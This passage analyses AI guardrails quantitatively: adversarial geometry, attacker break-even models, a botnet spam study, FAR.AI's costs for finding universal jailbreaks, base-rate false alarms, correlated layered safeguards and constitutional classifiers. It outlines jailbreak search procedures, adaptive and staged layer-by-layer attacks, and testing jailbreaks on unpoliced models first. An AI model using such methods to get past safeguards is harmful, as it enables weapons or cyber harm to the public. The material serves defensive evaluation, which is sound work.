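Geometric proofs about image classifiers have yet another starting point. An adversarial example is an input, such as a photograph, that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Spheres*, suspected that such examples come from the geometry of spaces with many dimensions. (A picture with a million pixels is a point in a space with at least a million dimensions, one for each pixel's brightness.)

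They tested the idea on artificial data in 500 dimensions. The points lie on two spheres with the same centre, one with radius 1 and the other with radius 1.3, and the classifier has to determine which sphere a point is on. Suppose it is right about a share p of the inner sphere. Gilmer and colleagues prove that the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is then at most about

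Φ⁻¹(p) / √n,

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies. For p = 99%, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33, so with 500 dimensions the average distance is at most about 0.10. Two random points on the same sphere are typically 1.41 apart. Lower error rates give these distances:

| Error rate on the inner sphere | Greatest possible average distance to an error |
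|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.14 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.21 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.23 |

Reducing the error rate 100,000-fold only slightly more than doubles the distance to the nearest error. The limit applies to every classifier, because nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to its equator, whichever point we choose as the pole. Errors are farthest from other points when they all lie in a cap around one pole. But even a cap covering 1% of the surface extends almost to the equator, so it is close to almost every point on the sphere.

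"Adversarial Spheres" describes a neural network that made no errors on 20 million random points, yet a search still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. This classifier would have scored perfectly on a static test of any realistic size.

If the inner sphere represents attacks, the theorem implies that most attacks are close to one the detector misses, even if its miss rate is low. It doesn't imply that the miss rate is above zero, since a detector that blocks everything misses no attacks. A useful classifier can also avoid errors on this data. Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler network, whose form suited the problem, on 50 million points, and it made no errors on either sphere. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, also from 2018, describes another way to build a robust classifier for the same data.

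Real inputs are also unlikely to be spread evenly over a sphere. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that real data may have much more structure and concludes that high-dimensional geometry alone probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples. The result is even harder to apply to prompts, because changing a word doesn't move the input a definite distance and attackers needn't stay close to an original text.

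Shafi Goldwasser, a co-author of the filtering theorems, and others proved a more encouraging theorem in 2020 about classifiers that may answer "I don't know". As Gluch and colleagues describe it, the theorem provides a defence that rarely abstains on honest inputs and, with high probability, either classifies an attacker's input correctly or abstains. It requires the true rule for telling the classes apart to belong to a family simple enough to learn from examples, and nobody has identified such a family for harmful requests. But the theorem shows that an attacker's freedom to submit unusual inputs doesn't make a classifier worthless, provided the classifier can pass doubtful cases to a person.

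### From a proof to an attack

An error can be close to almost every input and still be very hard to find by chance. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) proves this for a simple model in which most inputs lie near an error. As the number of dimensions grows, the probability that a random change causes an error falls towards zero, even when the change is large enough to reach one.

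In the 500-dimensional spheres example, a random step of length 0.18 typically moves about 0.008 towards any particular target, because most of the movement is in irrelevant directions. An attacker who knows the right direction can cover the full 0.18 in one step. Finding the nearest error is intractable in general, but Gilmer and colleagues needed only a nearby one, and they could calculate a promising direction because they had full access to the network.

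How long an attacker must search matters for a guardrail, as it does for an encryption key. A proof that a miss exists holds whether finding it would take thousands of years of random guessing or only a few dozen tries, as the adaptive search typically needed when it beat PIGuard.

The proofs differ in how much they would help an attacker. Cohen's shows how to construct an attack, but the method requires a copy of the detector. Anyone can install an antivirus program and experiment with it, whereas the user of an online chatbot can usually only submit prompts and see the results. The attacks in the theorem by Ball and colleagues are quick to produce, but they work on a model built to decode them.

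Vassilev's proof doesn't help an attacker find a miss. He told NIST that his goal for defenders is to reach a state where "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers ...". A guardrail could meet that goal with infinitely many misses or fall far short of it with only a few. Which is true of a real guardrail depends on how much attackers must spend to find a miss, and nobody can work that out from a proof that one exists.

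## What it costs an attacker to find and reuse a miss

Vassilev wants new exploits to cost more to find than attackers can spend. A lower cost can be enough against people who attack for money, because they have reason to stop once an attack costs more than it brings in, even if they could afford to continue. Ebel and Mitra calculate this break-even point.

### When an attack stops paying

In their model, a successful attack earns the attacker G. Each try costs c and gets through with probability s, and the attacker decides in advance how many tries, y, to pay for. The expected profit is the gain times the chance of at least one success, minus the cost of the tries:

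G[1 − (1 − s)^y] − cy.

Each extra try adds less to the first term than the one before, because it matters only if all the others fail, but it always costs c. The most profitable number of tries is the one at which an extra try just pays for itself:

−ln(1 − s) × (1 − s)^y = c/G.

The left-hand side is largest when y is zero, where it equals −ln(1 − s). If even that is no more than c/G, the attacker does best by not attacking at all. Solving −ln(1 − s) = c/G for s gives the deterrence threshold:

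s = 1 − e^(−c/G).

When c is much smaller than G, the threshold is almost exactly c/G, the success rate at which an attacker breaks even on average.

Suppose that a success is worth $1,000 and a try costs $1. The threshold is then about 0.1%, and the attacker's best plan at different success rates looks like this:

| Chance that a try gets through | Tries worth paying for | Chance of success | Expected profit |
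|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44 | 99% | $946 |
| 1% | 230 | 90% | $671 |
| 0.27% | 368 | 63% | $262 |
| 0.2% | 347 | 50% | $154 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 0% | $0 |

As the detector improves from the first row to the third, the number of tries rises more than eightfold, although the attacker earns less. Ebel and Mitra compare this to an arms race. An increase in attacks after an operator improves a filter therefore doesn't necessarily mean the filter is failing. Attacks decline beyond the third row and stop at the threshold.

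Ebel and Mitra call the cost of pushing s down to the threshold the "Price of Deterrence". In their model, a small change in a system's initial vulnerability can switch the defender's best policy between pushing s all the way down to the threshold and doing nothing. Pushing s to the threshold is best when the defender has far more to lose than the attacker has to gain, after adjusting for each side's cost per unit of effort.

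The number of possible attacks doesn't appear in the threshold. An attacker with 10^1,000,000 prompts to choose from faces the same decision as one with a few thousand if s, c and G are the same.

But if a success is worth $10 million and a try still costs $1, the threshold falls to one in 10 million. Even against a remarkable detector that let through only one try in a million, this attacker could expect about $10 back from the first dollar spent. If the defender raised c, the cost of a try, from $1 to $100, the threshold would rise to one in 100,000, which is still very demanding. The threshold doesn't apply to attackers who don't care about profit.

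Real attackers also don't know s exactly, and many can stop at the first success instead of paying for every try in advance. Stopping early hardly changes the threshold, because such an attacker pays c/s on average for a success, so the attack is profitable if s is above c/G. Attackers who dislike risk would stay away sooner than the model predicts, while overconfident ones would attack at a loss.

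### Twenty-eight sales from 350 million messages

In 2008, computer scientists measured these quantities for a real criminal business. Storm was a botnet, a network of infected computers that criminals controlled remotely and used to send spam. The researchers ran their own machines inside it and altered some of the outgoing spam so that the links led to harmless copies of the advertised websites.

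Over 26 days, the botnet tried to send nearly 350 million of the altered messages, which advertised an online pharmacy. They led to 10,522 visits and 28 attempted purchases, or one attempted purchase for every 12 million messages. The copied site showed an error at the checkout, so some of the 28 might not have paid. If all of them had, they would have spent a total of $2,732.

That is about $8 per million messages, and the researchers thought the spammer probably had to split it evenly with the pharmacy's operators. Professional spammers charged around $80 to send a million messages, so anyone who hired them for this campaign would have lost money unless the spammers cut their price to a twentieth of that. The researchers inferred that Storm's owners were using the computers they had infected to send their own spam, and that their main expense was the equivalent of two or three good programmers.

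A filter doesn't have to be close to perfect to ruin a business with such thin returns. The researchers, who saw only about 1.5% of the botnet, estimated that the whole pharmacy campaign would bring in $3.5 million a year, or $1.75 million after the split. Suppose the campaign cost $1 million a year to run, leaving a profit of $750,000. If every email provider's filter then missed 1% of spam instead of 2%, half as many messages would arrive and the spammer's income would fall to $875,000. Most recipients would barely notice, but the spammer would lose $125,000 a year.

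Spammers had nevertheless survived years of filtering by 2008, perhaps partly because filters varied so much in effectiveness. None of the pharmacy spam reached the inboxes of the researchers' test accounts at Hotmail, and fewer than one message in 10,000 did at Gmail and Yahoo. A commercial filter at the researchers' department let through about one in 760, and many smaller email domains seemed to have no effective protection. Most of the 28 buyers probably had poorly protected addresses.

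The same filters would have done less harm to Storm's attempts to infect computers than to its pill sales. About one in 230,000 infection messages succeeded, more than 50 times the rate for pill messages. These results come from one botnet in 2008, and the researchers warned against applying their rates to other spam.

### The price of a universal jailbreak

A spammer needs millions of messages to get through, but someone who wants a language model's help with a weapon may need only one universal jailbreak, which can be reused for most harmful requests in a subject area. Their main difficulty is finding the first one.

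In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, estimated that cost for four leading models in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The team started with 67 jailbreaking techniques, most adapted from public sources. These combine into more than 10^8 variants, far too many to test, so the team tried 1,000 chosen at random and 500 that an experienced tester had put together, using the same 1,500 on every model.

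They counted a variant as universal if it got harmful help with at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. To save money, they first tried each variant on 8 requests per area, then on 24, and dropped it for that area if it failed more than half.

| Model | Universal among 1,000 random variants | Universal among 500 expert variants | Average cost of finding one at random |
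|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

All four models faced the same attack space, so its size can't explain why their costs differed more than a hundredfold. The difference comes mainly from how common the misses are. About 6% of the random variants were universal against Grok 4.5, which suggests some 6 million among the 10^8. None of the 1,000 variants tried against Claude Fable 5 were universal, but the true rate could still be up to 0.3%, or 300,000 variants. Even at that rate, a random search would need over 300 tries on average to find one, compared with 16 for Grok. The search would take longer if the rate were lower and would never succeed if it were zero.

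The odds also depend on the attacker's skill. The expert's variants were universal 77% of the time against Grok and 46% against Gemini, but the expert did no better than chance against the other two models.

The dollar figures come from two different calculations. The $58 and $278 are what FAR.AI spent on random variants divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The $14,200 comes from a more elaborate estimate for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak and works through the variants in random order:

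1. Try a variant on 8 requests, and drop it unless at least 4 succeed.
2. Try each survivor on more requests, up to a total of 103, to check that it is reliable.
3. Stop at the first variant that passes.

If q is the share of variants that survive the first step, the attacker uses 8 + 95q requests per variant on average. If a request costs 5 cents and q is 10%, each variant takes 17.5 requests, or about 88 cents. If one variant in 20 passes both steps, finding a universal jailbreak costs about $17.50. Timm and colleagues raise this estimate if the successful variants are near-duplicates, because ten versions of one idea are harder to find than ten different ideas.

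For a model with no successes, this method gives a lower limit on the cost. If a universal jailbreak exists among the variants, FAR.AI is 95% confident that finding it this way would cost at least $14,200. By the same method, the cost was $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the area. The strongest models were therefore at least 68 times as expensive to break as Grok and at least 24 times as expensive as Gemini. The exception was biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models.

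These estimates cover only the fees for using the model, not the attacker's time or the accounts that the provider closes, and they assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, therefore describes them as a measure of how hard an attack is to find, not a market price. Timm and colleagues also didn't check whether the models' answers were accurate, so some of the jailbreaks may be less useful than they look. But their automated graders missed about 24% of real successes, so the models may be somewhat more vulnerable than the table suggests.

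The most important attacks that Timm and colleagues left out are adaptive ones. Each needs its own search against a live model, which would have cost too much to repeat across so many variants and requests. They accept that such attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. FAR.AI's Adam Gleave also said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible. In experiments by Nasr and colleagues, adaptive searches beat defences that had stopped almost every fixed attack, so an adaptive attacker might break Claude Fable 5 for less than $14,200. The low prices are firmer evidence because they show that Grok could be broken without an adaptive attack.

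A single harmful answer is easier to get than a universal jailbreak, even from newer models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that one attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 5.7% chance of success against Google's Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both from November 2026. If every attempt had the same chance, an attacker would need about 18 attempts on average against Gemini 4 Neon and 71 against GPT-6.2 Astra. At $1 an attempt, neither model would deter someone who valued the answer at $100.

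### What makes a miss cheaper

An attacker who can reuse a miss spreads the cost of finding it over many requests. A universal jailbreak that costs $278 to find costs about 28 cents per request if it works for a thousand requests, which is why it is such a different threat from a single successful prompt. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a grading system that takes this difference into account. It would rate a jailbreak by the capabilities it gives the attacker, its scope and how easy it is to deploy, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026).

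Once someone has found a miss and shared it, others can reuse it with almost no effort. *Security Stress Test* (FAR.AI, 2026) describes a publicly available jailbreak for an older DeepSeek model that also worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Attackers with little skill succeeded 98 to 100% of the time in every area tested.

An attacker who can choose between models also needs to break only the cheapest one. If Claude Fable 5 costs more than $14,200 to break and Grok 4.5 costs $58, a person who wants information that either could provide will pay $58. FAR.AI expects people to try several other models when one refuses. The stronger safeguard raises this attacker's cost only if the weaker model can't provide the information or the attacker gives up before finding that model. In a prompt injection, the attacker can't choose the model because the victim has already chosen the assistant,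 so the attacker must get past whatever protects it.

AI also replaces labour that an attacker would otherwise have to do or pay for. A person who spreads a harmful request over a long conversation has to write every message, but a language model can write them automatically. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) tested seven methods for attacking a model over several turns of conversation, including automated ones, against a small open model. Training the model to examine the whole conversation for signs of manipulation reduced the attacks' average success rate from 74.9% to 14.5% and significantly increased the effort needed for each success. The extra effort would matter to a person typing the messages, but if a program writes them for a few cents, several times the effort may still cost less than a dollar.

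Some detectors take little effort to beat because they rely on features that an attacker can easily change. Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, studied four types of classifier that identify phishing websites from 30 features, such as the form of the web address and the age of the domain. Each feature has three possible values, so there are 3^30, or about 200 trillion, combinations. All four classifiers did very well on a static test.

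Allagan and colleagues then rated the effort of each change to a website in units. A change that a criminal could make within a day, such as a small edit to the page, counted as one unit, and one that takes weeks, such as building up a record of visitors, counted as four. For each website that a classifier had caught, a program found the set of changes that would get it past the classifier with the least effort. The median effort was 2 units for all four classifiers. More than 80% of the changes involved the same few features, three for each classifier, so the trillions of other combinations hardly mattered.

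The paper also proves a "cost floor". If at least half of the websites that a classifier catches can evade it with a single change of the lowest-cost type, the median cost of evasion can't be higher than the cost of that change. This is true almost by definition, as Allagan and colleagues more or less acknowledge. It doesn't prove that every classifier must have a low evasion cost, since one that ignored the easily changed features might not meet the condition. The stronger evidence is that four quite different classifiers all had the same median cost.

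A more sophisticated classifier may therefore hinder an attacker less than a better choice of features. Phishing campaigns typically last less than 21 hours, so a criminal has no time to give a new domain a history. But features that are hard to change help only if features that are easy to change can't outweigh them. Allagan and colleagues tested a set of eight features that were mostly slow to change, and the attacker's median cost was still 2. One of the eight was the site's security certificate, which anyone can get free within a day.

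### What makes a miss more expensive

The simplest way to make each try use up more of an attacker's resources is to penalize failure. Suppose that 1% of tries get past a guardrail and the provider closes an account at the first flagged try. An attacker then needs 100 tries on average to get one success, and about 100 accounts, because each failure uses one up.

The effect of such a ban depends on the price of a new account. At 10 cents each, 100 accounts cost $10, which would stop almost nobody. At $10 each, they cost $1,000, so an attacker who expected to gain $1,000 would only break even. The guardrail's miss rate is the same in both cases. Identity checks can make extra accounts much harder to get, because someone who must show a passport can't easily open a second one. The checks also create a record that the police can use.

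However, closing accounts at the first flag would hurt honest users. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a person who made 1,000 legitimate requests would have a 63% chance of losing their account. If the provider waited for three flags, far fewer honest users would lose their accounts, but the attacker would need only about 34 accounts per success.

Email providers have long used a similar penalty, refusing mail from computers that have sent spam. In the 2008 experiment, 81% of the infected computers that reported on their deliveries appeared on a widely used blacklist. Of those listed after they started sending, half were listed within an hour and a half. But Storm's owners could lose many computers and replace them, because by the researchers' estimate its messages were infecting between 3,500 and 8,500 new ones a day.

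A ban also works only on attempts that the operator can see. A criminal can first practise a jailbreak on a model whose operator doesn't close accounts, then use it on one whose operator does. Once the attacker has found a miss, using it doesn't trigger a ban, because the detector doesn't flag it.

Patching limits how long an attacker can reuse a miss. Suppose a miss costs $5,000 to find and the attacker uses it 100 times a day. Each use has cost $1.67 if the operator takes 30 days to block it, and $50 if the operator takes one day. To raise the attacker's cost per use, the operator doesn't have to fix every possible miss, but it does have to notice and block the ones attackers are using.

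Attackers have less reason to share a jailbreak when operators patch quickly, because the model's developer can also see what is posted on a public forum. Timm and colleagues adapted the public jailbreaks they collected instead of copying them, since they expected providers to have blocked the exact wording of widely shared ones. An attacker with a valuable jailbreak therefore has a reason to keep it secret and use it sparingly, which also limits the harm it does. Attackers had no such reason with the DeepSeek jailbreak, because it had not been patched.

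Patching can also disrupt the defender's own service. F5 (2026), a security company, reports that Amazon researchers got Claude Fable 5 to identify a few known software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. On 12 June the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it had to shut the model down for everyone, although it argued that the jailbreak was narrow. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*, the model returned on 1 July, after the problem had been dealt with. The shutdown kept people from using the jailbreak on the public model for almost three weeks, but it also stopped all legitimate work with the model.

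### Whether guardrails put attackers off

As evidence that guardrails don't deter attackers, Schulhoff cites his contestants, who took a bit longer to get past them but didn't give up.

The deterrence model predicts this result. Contestants give up little besides time, because the organisers want people to attack and nobody risks prosecution. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues describe, the prizes averaged $500 per challenge. If a try takes a minute and the contestant values an hour at $10, c is about 17 cents and the threshold is about one in 3,000. On one of the hardest combinations in that contest, about 1% of submissions succeeded, which is 30 times the threshold. Even a contestant who shared the prize with several others would have had good reason to continue, and some people would have attacked for fun.

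If a thief hoped to steal $500 from the same system and lost a $20 account with each flagged try, the thief would need to succeed on about 4% of tries to break even. At a success rate of 1%, the thief would spend around $2,000 to steal $500. The same guardrail would then deter the thief but not the contestant, because the thief would have to pay to replace each banned account. Schulhoff's observation therefore applies best to systems where failed tries cost nothing, such as a chatbot that anyone can use without logging in.

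Contestants may also be less persistent than some criminals. A thief who could take $50,000 would have a threshold of 0.04% under the same conditions, so a success rate of 1% wouldn't deter them. A contest with small prizes can't show how long such a person would keep trying.

Schulhoff also wrote, in the article he last amended in February 2026, that nobody had yet seen a really damaging prompt injection or jailbreak, partly because few companies had deployed agents and partly because the agents weren't very good. Yet contestants had been beating guardrails for years. If he was right, most criminals stayed away more because there was little to steal than because guardrails were hard to beat. This suggests that a guardrail that deters thieves today may stop deterring them once agents control more money, even if its miss rate doesn't change.

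The evidence from actual criminals is mixed. Storm's owners kept sending spam despite the filters, because the messages that got through apparently still made money. Phishers mostly use a website for less than a day instead of spending weeks making it look established, which suggests that they avoid expensive methods. But many may abandon a site only because someone has taken it down. Neither case shows how many would-be attackers never started.

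A company could get better evidence by recording how many attempts each suspicious account makes before and after the company introduces a guardrail or a stricter ban. If the attempts fell, the company would know that it had become a less attractive target, but not whether the attackers had given up or moved to a weaker model, where it couldn't see them.

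## Rare attacks, false alarms and detectors in layers

A company that bans suspicious accounts, or counts their attacks, relies on its detector's alarms. When attacks are rare, most of those alarms are false, even if the detector is good. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked out the consequences for intrusion detection systems, programs that search a computer network's records for signs of a break-in.

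### Ten thousand alarms for 95 attacks

Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, and 100 of them are attacks. Its detector catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the 999,900 legitimate requests. That produces 95 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so only 0.94% of the alarms are correct.

Most people who hear "95%" and "1%" expect the opposite, because they forget that the two percentages apply to groups of very different sizes. If b is the base rate, c the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate, Bayes' theorem gives the share of alarms that are real:

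bc / [bc + (1 − b)f].

Improving the catch rate hardly changes this share. A detector that caught all 100 attacks would raise it only from 0.94% to 0.99%. Reducing false alarms does much more:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 90% |

Axelsson's example is a small network that produces a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Even if a detector recognised all 20 of those records, it would need a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson doubted that any detector could achieve that rate while catching 50 to 70% of intrusions. He concluded that an intrusion detector is limited by its ability to avoid false alarms, not its ability to recognise attacks. He admitted that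 his base rate was a guess, but a different guess would change the required false-alarm rate without changing the argument.

He also worried that a security officer who receives 100 false alarms a day along with two real ones would soon stop caring about any of them. He cites a 1940s US Marine Corps sabotage manual that advises getting around alarm systems in the daytime, when guards are used to false alarms. An alarm that everyone ignores helps the attacker as much as a missed detection, so too many false alarms can make a detector's effective miss rate much higher than its test results suggest.

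Whether a low share of real alarms makes a detector useless depends on what happens after an alarm. If the service in the example blocks every flagged request, it turns away 105 legitimate customers for each attack it stops. A shop trying to prevent $50 thefts would lose money this way, but blocking could still make sense if an attack did more than 105 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. If an analyst instead spends five minutes on each alarm, the reviews take 841 hours a day, which requires about 105 people working eight-hour shifts. Each of them would see roughly one real attack a day.

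But if an alarm only triggers an automated check that costs one cent, the checks cost about $101 a day, or just over $1 for each attack the detector found. The detector is still useful, because attacks are 94 times as common among the flagged requests as in the traffic as a whole. The unflagged requests are also safer, with five attacks among them, or one in about 198,000, compared with one in 10,000 without the detector.

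### Two detectors and two rules

Suppose the service adds a second detector with the same error rates, and the two detectors err independently. The new detector is then as likely to catch an attack that the old one missed as any other attack. The service can block a request if either detector flags it, or only if both do.

| Arrangement | Attacks missed, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
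|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 5 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Two, either may block | 0.25 | 19,898 | 0.5% |
| Two, both must agree | 9.75 | 100 | 47% |

If either detector can block a request on its own, an attack gets through only when both miss it, so the miss rate is 5% × 5% = 0.25%. False alarms nearly double, because each detector adds its own. If both must flag a request to block it, legitimate customers are refused only when both flag them by mistake, which happens 1% × 1% = 0.01% of the time. But an attack then needs to evade only one detector, and the chance that both catch it is 95% × 95% = 90.25%.

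Letting either detector block stops 4.75 more attacks than one detector alone and causes 9,899 more false alarms, or about 2,080 for each extra attack stopped. Requiring both to agree misses 4.75 more attacks than one detector alone and causes 9,899 fewer false alarms. An owner who considers a missed attack more than about 2,080 times as bad as a false alarm should therefore let either detector block, and otherwise should require agreement. If running the detectors costs nothing, one of the two combinations always beats a single detector.

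Running the detectors takes computing power, but the agreement rule needs less of it because the service can run a lightweight detector on every request and a better one only on the requests the first flags. In the example, the better detector would examine 10,094 requests instead of a million, so it could use almost 100 times as much computing power per request for the same total.

This arrangement is called a cascade. Its drawback is that the second detector, which takes more compute, never checks the attacks that the first one misses. Designers therefore set the first detector's threshold low. Suppose it catches 99% of attacks and flags 5% of legitimate requests, which would be far too many to refuse. If the second detector catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate requests that reach it, the cascade catches 94% of attacks and refuses only 0.05% of legitimate requests.

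All of this depends on the detectors making independent errors. With ten such detectors, any of which could block an attack, the same arithmetic gives a miss rate of about one in ten trillion. That figure isn't credible for real detectors, because attacks that are hard for one to recognise are often hard for the others too.

### When detectors miss the same attacks

Suppose instead that the second detector misses half of the attacks that the first one misses. If either detector can block an attack, the combined miss rate is 5% × 50% = 2.5%. The second detector is still useful because it halves the miss rate, but 2.5% is ten times the 0.25% we would get if their misses were independent.

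Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula. If two detectors have miss rates m₁ and m₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share of attacks that both miss is

m₁m₂ + ρ√[m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)].

If two detectors each miss 5% of attacks, their combined miss rate is 0.25% + 4.75% × ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. The 2.5% in the example corresponds to a correlation of 0.47. Even a correlation of 0.05, which would be hard to notice in a small test, nearly doubles the combined miss rate from 0.25% to 0.49%.

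False alarms can overlap as well. If the second detector repeats half of the first one's false alarms, requiring both to agree leaves about 5,000 false alarms a day instead of 100. Correlated errors therefore reduce the benefit of either rule. To reduce misses, an owner needs detectors that miss different attacks, and to reduce false alarms, detectors that wrongly flag different legitimate requests.

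Engineers ran into the same problem decades earlier with ordinary software. They hoped to make critical systems more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions together and taking a majority vote. This works best if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

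Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. After each version passed 200 tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 versions on a million random cases and compared their answers with those of a program that had been through several million tests.

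Individually, the versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of cases. Two or more versions failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with the roughly 126 expected if failures had been independent. One version from the University of Virginia failed in 323 cases. A version from the University of California, Irvine, failed in all 323 of them, although that version failed in fewer than 0.1% of cases overall.

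Some of the students had made the same mistake. For example, more than one checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also counts. People who work separately can still make the same mistakes, because some parts of a problem are hard for almost everyone.

The experiment used small programs and a single problem, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to others. They said that multiple versions might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that they were useless. Supporters of the method disputed the work, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that no experiment can establish independence at the extremely low failure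 rates that life-critical software needs, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it.

The million test cases were random, whereas an adaptive attacker would look for the 1,255 that caused joint failures and use nothing else.

### Seven safeguards around one model

An August 2026 study by Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how often different jailbreak defences miss the same attacks. They tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, a small open model, and later repeated the work with Llama 2-7B. Two safeguards were filters that examined the prompt's wording, two were probes that read the model's internal activity, and one was a guard model, a separate language model that judged both prompts and answers. The other two were an added instruction that encouraged refusals and a method that altered copies of the prompt and took a majority vote on the results.

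Alotaibi and Ahmed used an automated search to attack each safeguard separately with 100 harmful requests, adapting the prompts to each safeguard. They ran the search three times, recorded which requests succeeded against each safeguard, and calculated the correlation in successes for every pair of safeguards. For the 15 pairs that didn't include the guard model, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65.

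Two runs of the same search against the model with no safeguards had a correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards exceeded that by more than 0.026, which is well within the measurement's uncertainty. The safeguards did fail on many of the same requests, but the study found no evidence that similarities between particular safeguards were the reason. Some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, whatever safeguards the model has. Knight and Leveson suggested a similar explanation for their programs, that the difficulty lay in the problem itself.

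The owner of a layered system mainly needs to know how much gets through all the layers together. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured this too, by attacking the assembled system:

| Safeguards on Vicuna-7B | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 8% |
| Guard model only | 3% | 26% |
| Six layers, without the guard model | 57% | 82% |
| All seven layers | 2% | 83% |

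Together, the six weaker safeguards let 57% of attacks through, compared with 65% for the best of them used alone. Multiplying the attack success rates against each safeguard gives an estimate of only 14%. That calculation counts the model's own refusals six times, since an attack that fails against the bare model will usually fail against each safeguard too. A more careful estimate, which counts only the requests that beat all six safeguards separately, is 47%.

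Adding six layers to the guard model made no measurable difference to the share of attacks that succeeded, since 2% and 3% are too close to distinguish in this test. But the share of harmless requests refused rose from 26% to 83%. When each safeguard ran alone, only 60% of the harmless requests were refused by at least one of them. The other 23 percentage points came from the layers interfering with each other, because some change the text that the model or a later layer sees. These harmless requests were counterparts to the harmful ones, so the refusal rate in everyday use would be lower.

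A layer that looks redundant against one kind of attack might be valuable against another, so the owner may have reason to keep more than the guard model. Alotaibi and Ahmed also tried a different attack, in which a language model rewrote its own requests, and it succeeded against the guard model 19% of the time with a thirtieth as many tries. The models in the study are small and old, and Alotaibi and Ahmed chose Vicuna because it is easy to attack, so the percentages are weak evidence about the newest commercial systems.

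An attacker can also target the layers one at a time. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) report in *STACK* that a staged attack succeeded 71% of the time against a layered pipeline that had held earlier attacks to a 0% success rate.

Layers that do different jobs, such as a detector and a limit on an agent's permissions, are more likely to fail separately. Two classifiers that read the same text and had similar training are much more likely to miss the same attacks.

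### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which Schulhoff cited as a guardrail that has helped, are the layered detectors with the most detailed published tests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version. One classifier checks the user's prompt and can block it. Another scores the model's answer after every token, so it can stop a harmful answer partway through.

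Both classifiers are language models that Anthropic trained on artificial examples. Another language model wrote those examples from the company's rules, the "constitution". The rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. When a new danger appears, Anthropic can add it to the rules and generate new examples.

To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes rewarding people for finding security flaws. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues count 183 active participants and estimate that they spent 4,720 hours trying, though the true number could be from about 3,200 to 7,400. Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail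 an unguarded model would give.

The prototype achieved this while refusing about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot. At a million requests a day, as in the earlier example, that would be about 440,000 refusals. The test therefore showed that attackers have trouble with a very strict detector, but a company couldn't have deployed it.

Sharma and colleagues also replayed a sample of the participants' prompts to measure what each layer contributed. With only Claude's own training to resist them, 14% succeeded. Adding the classifier that reads prompts reduced this to 2%, and adding the one that reads answers reduced it to 0.5%. The second classifier thus stopped three-quarters of the attacks that got past the first, a much larger benefit per added layer than the six extra layers gave around Vicuna. However, the test was static, so attackers could not adapt their prompts to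 the defenses being tested.

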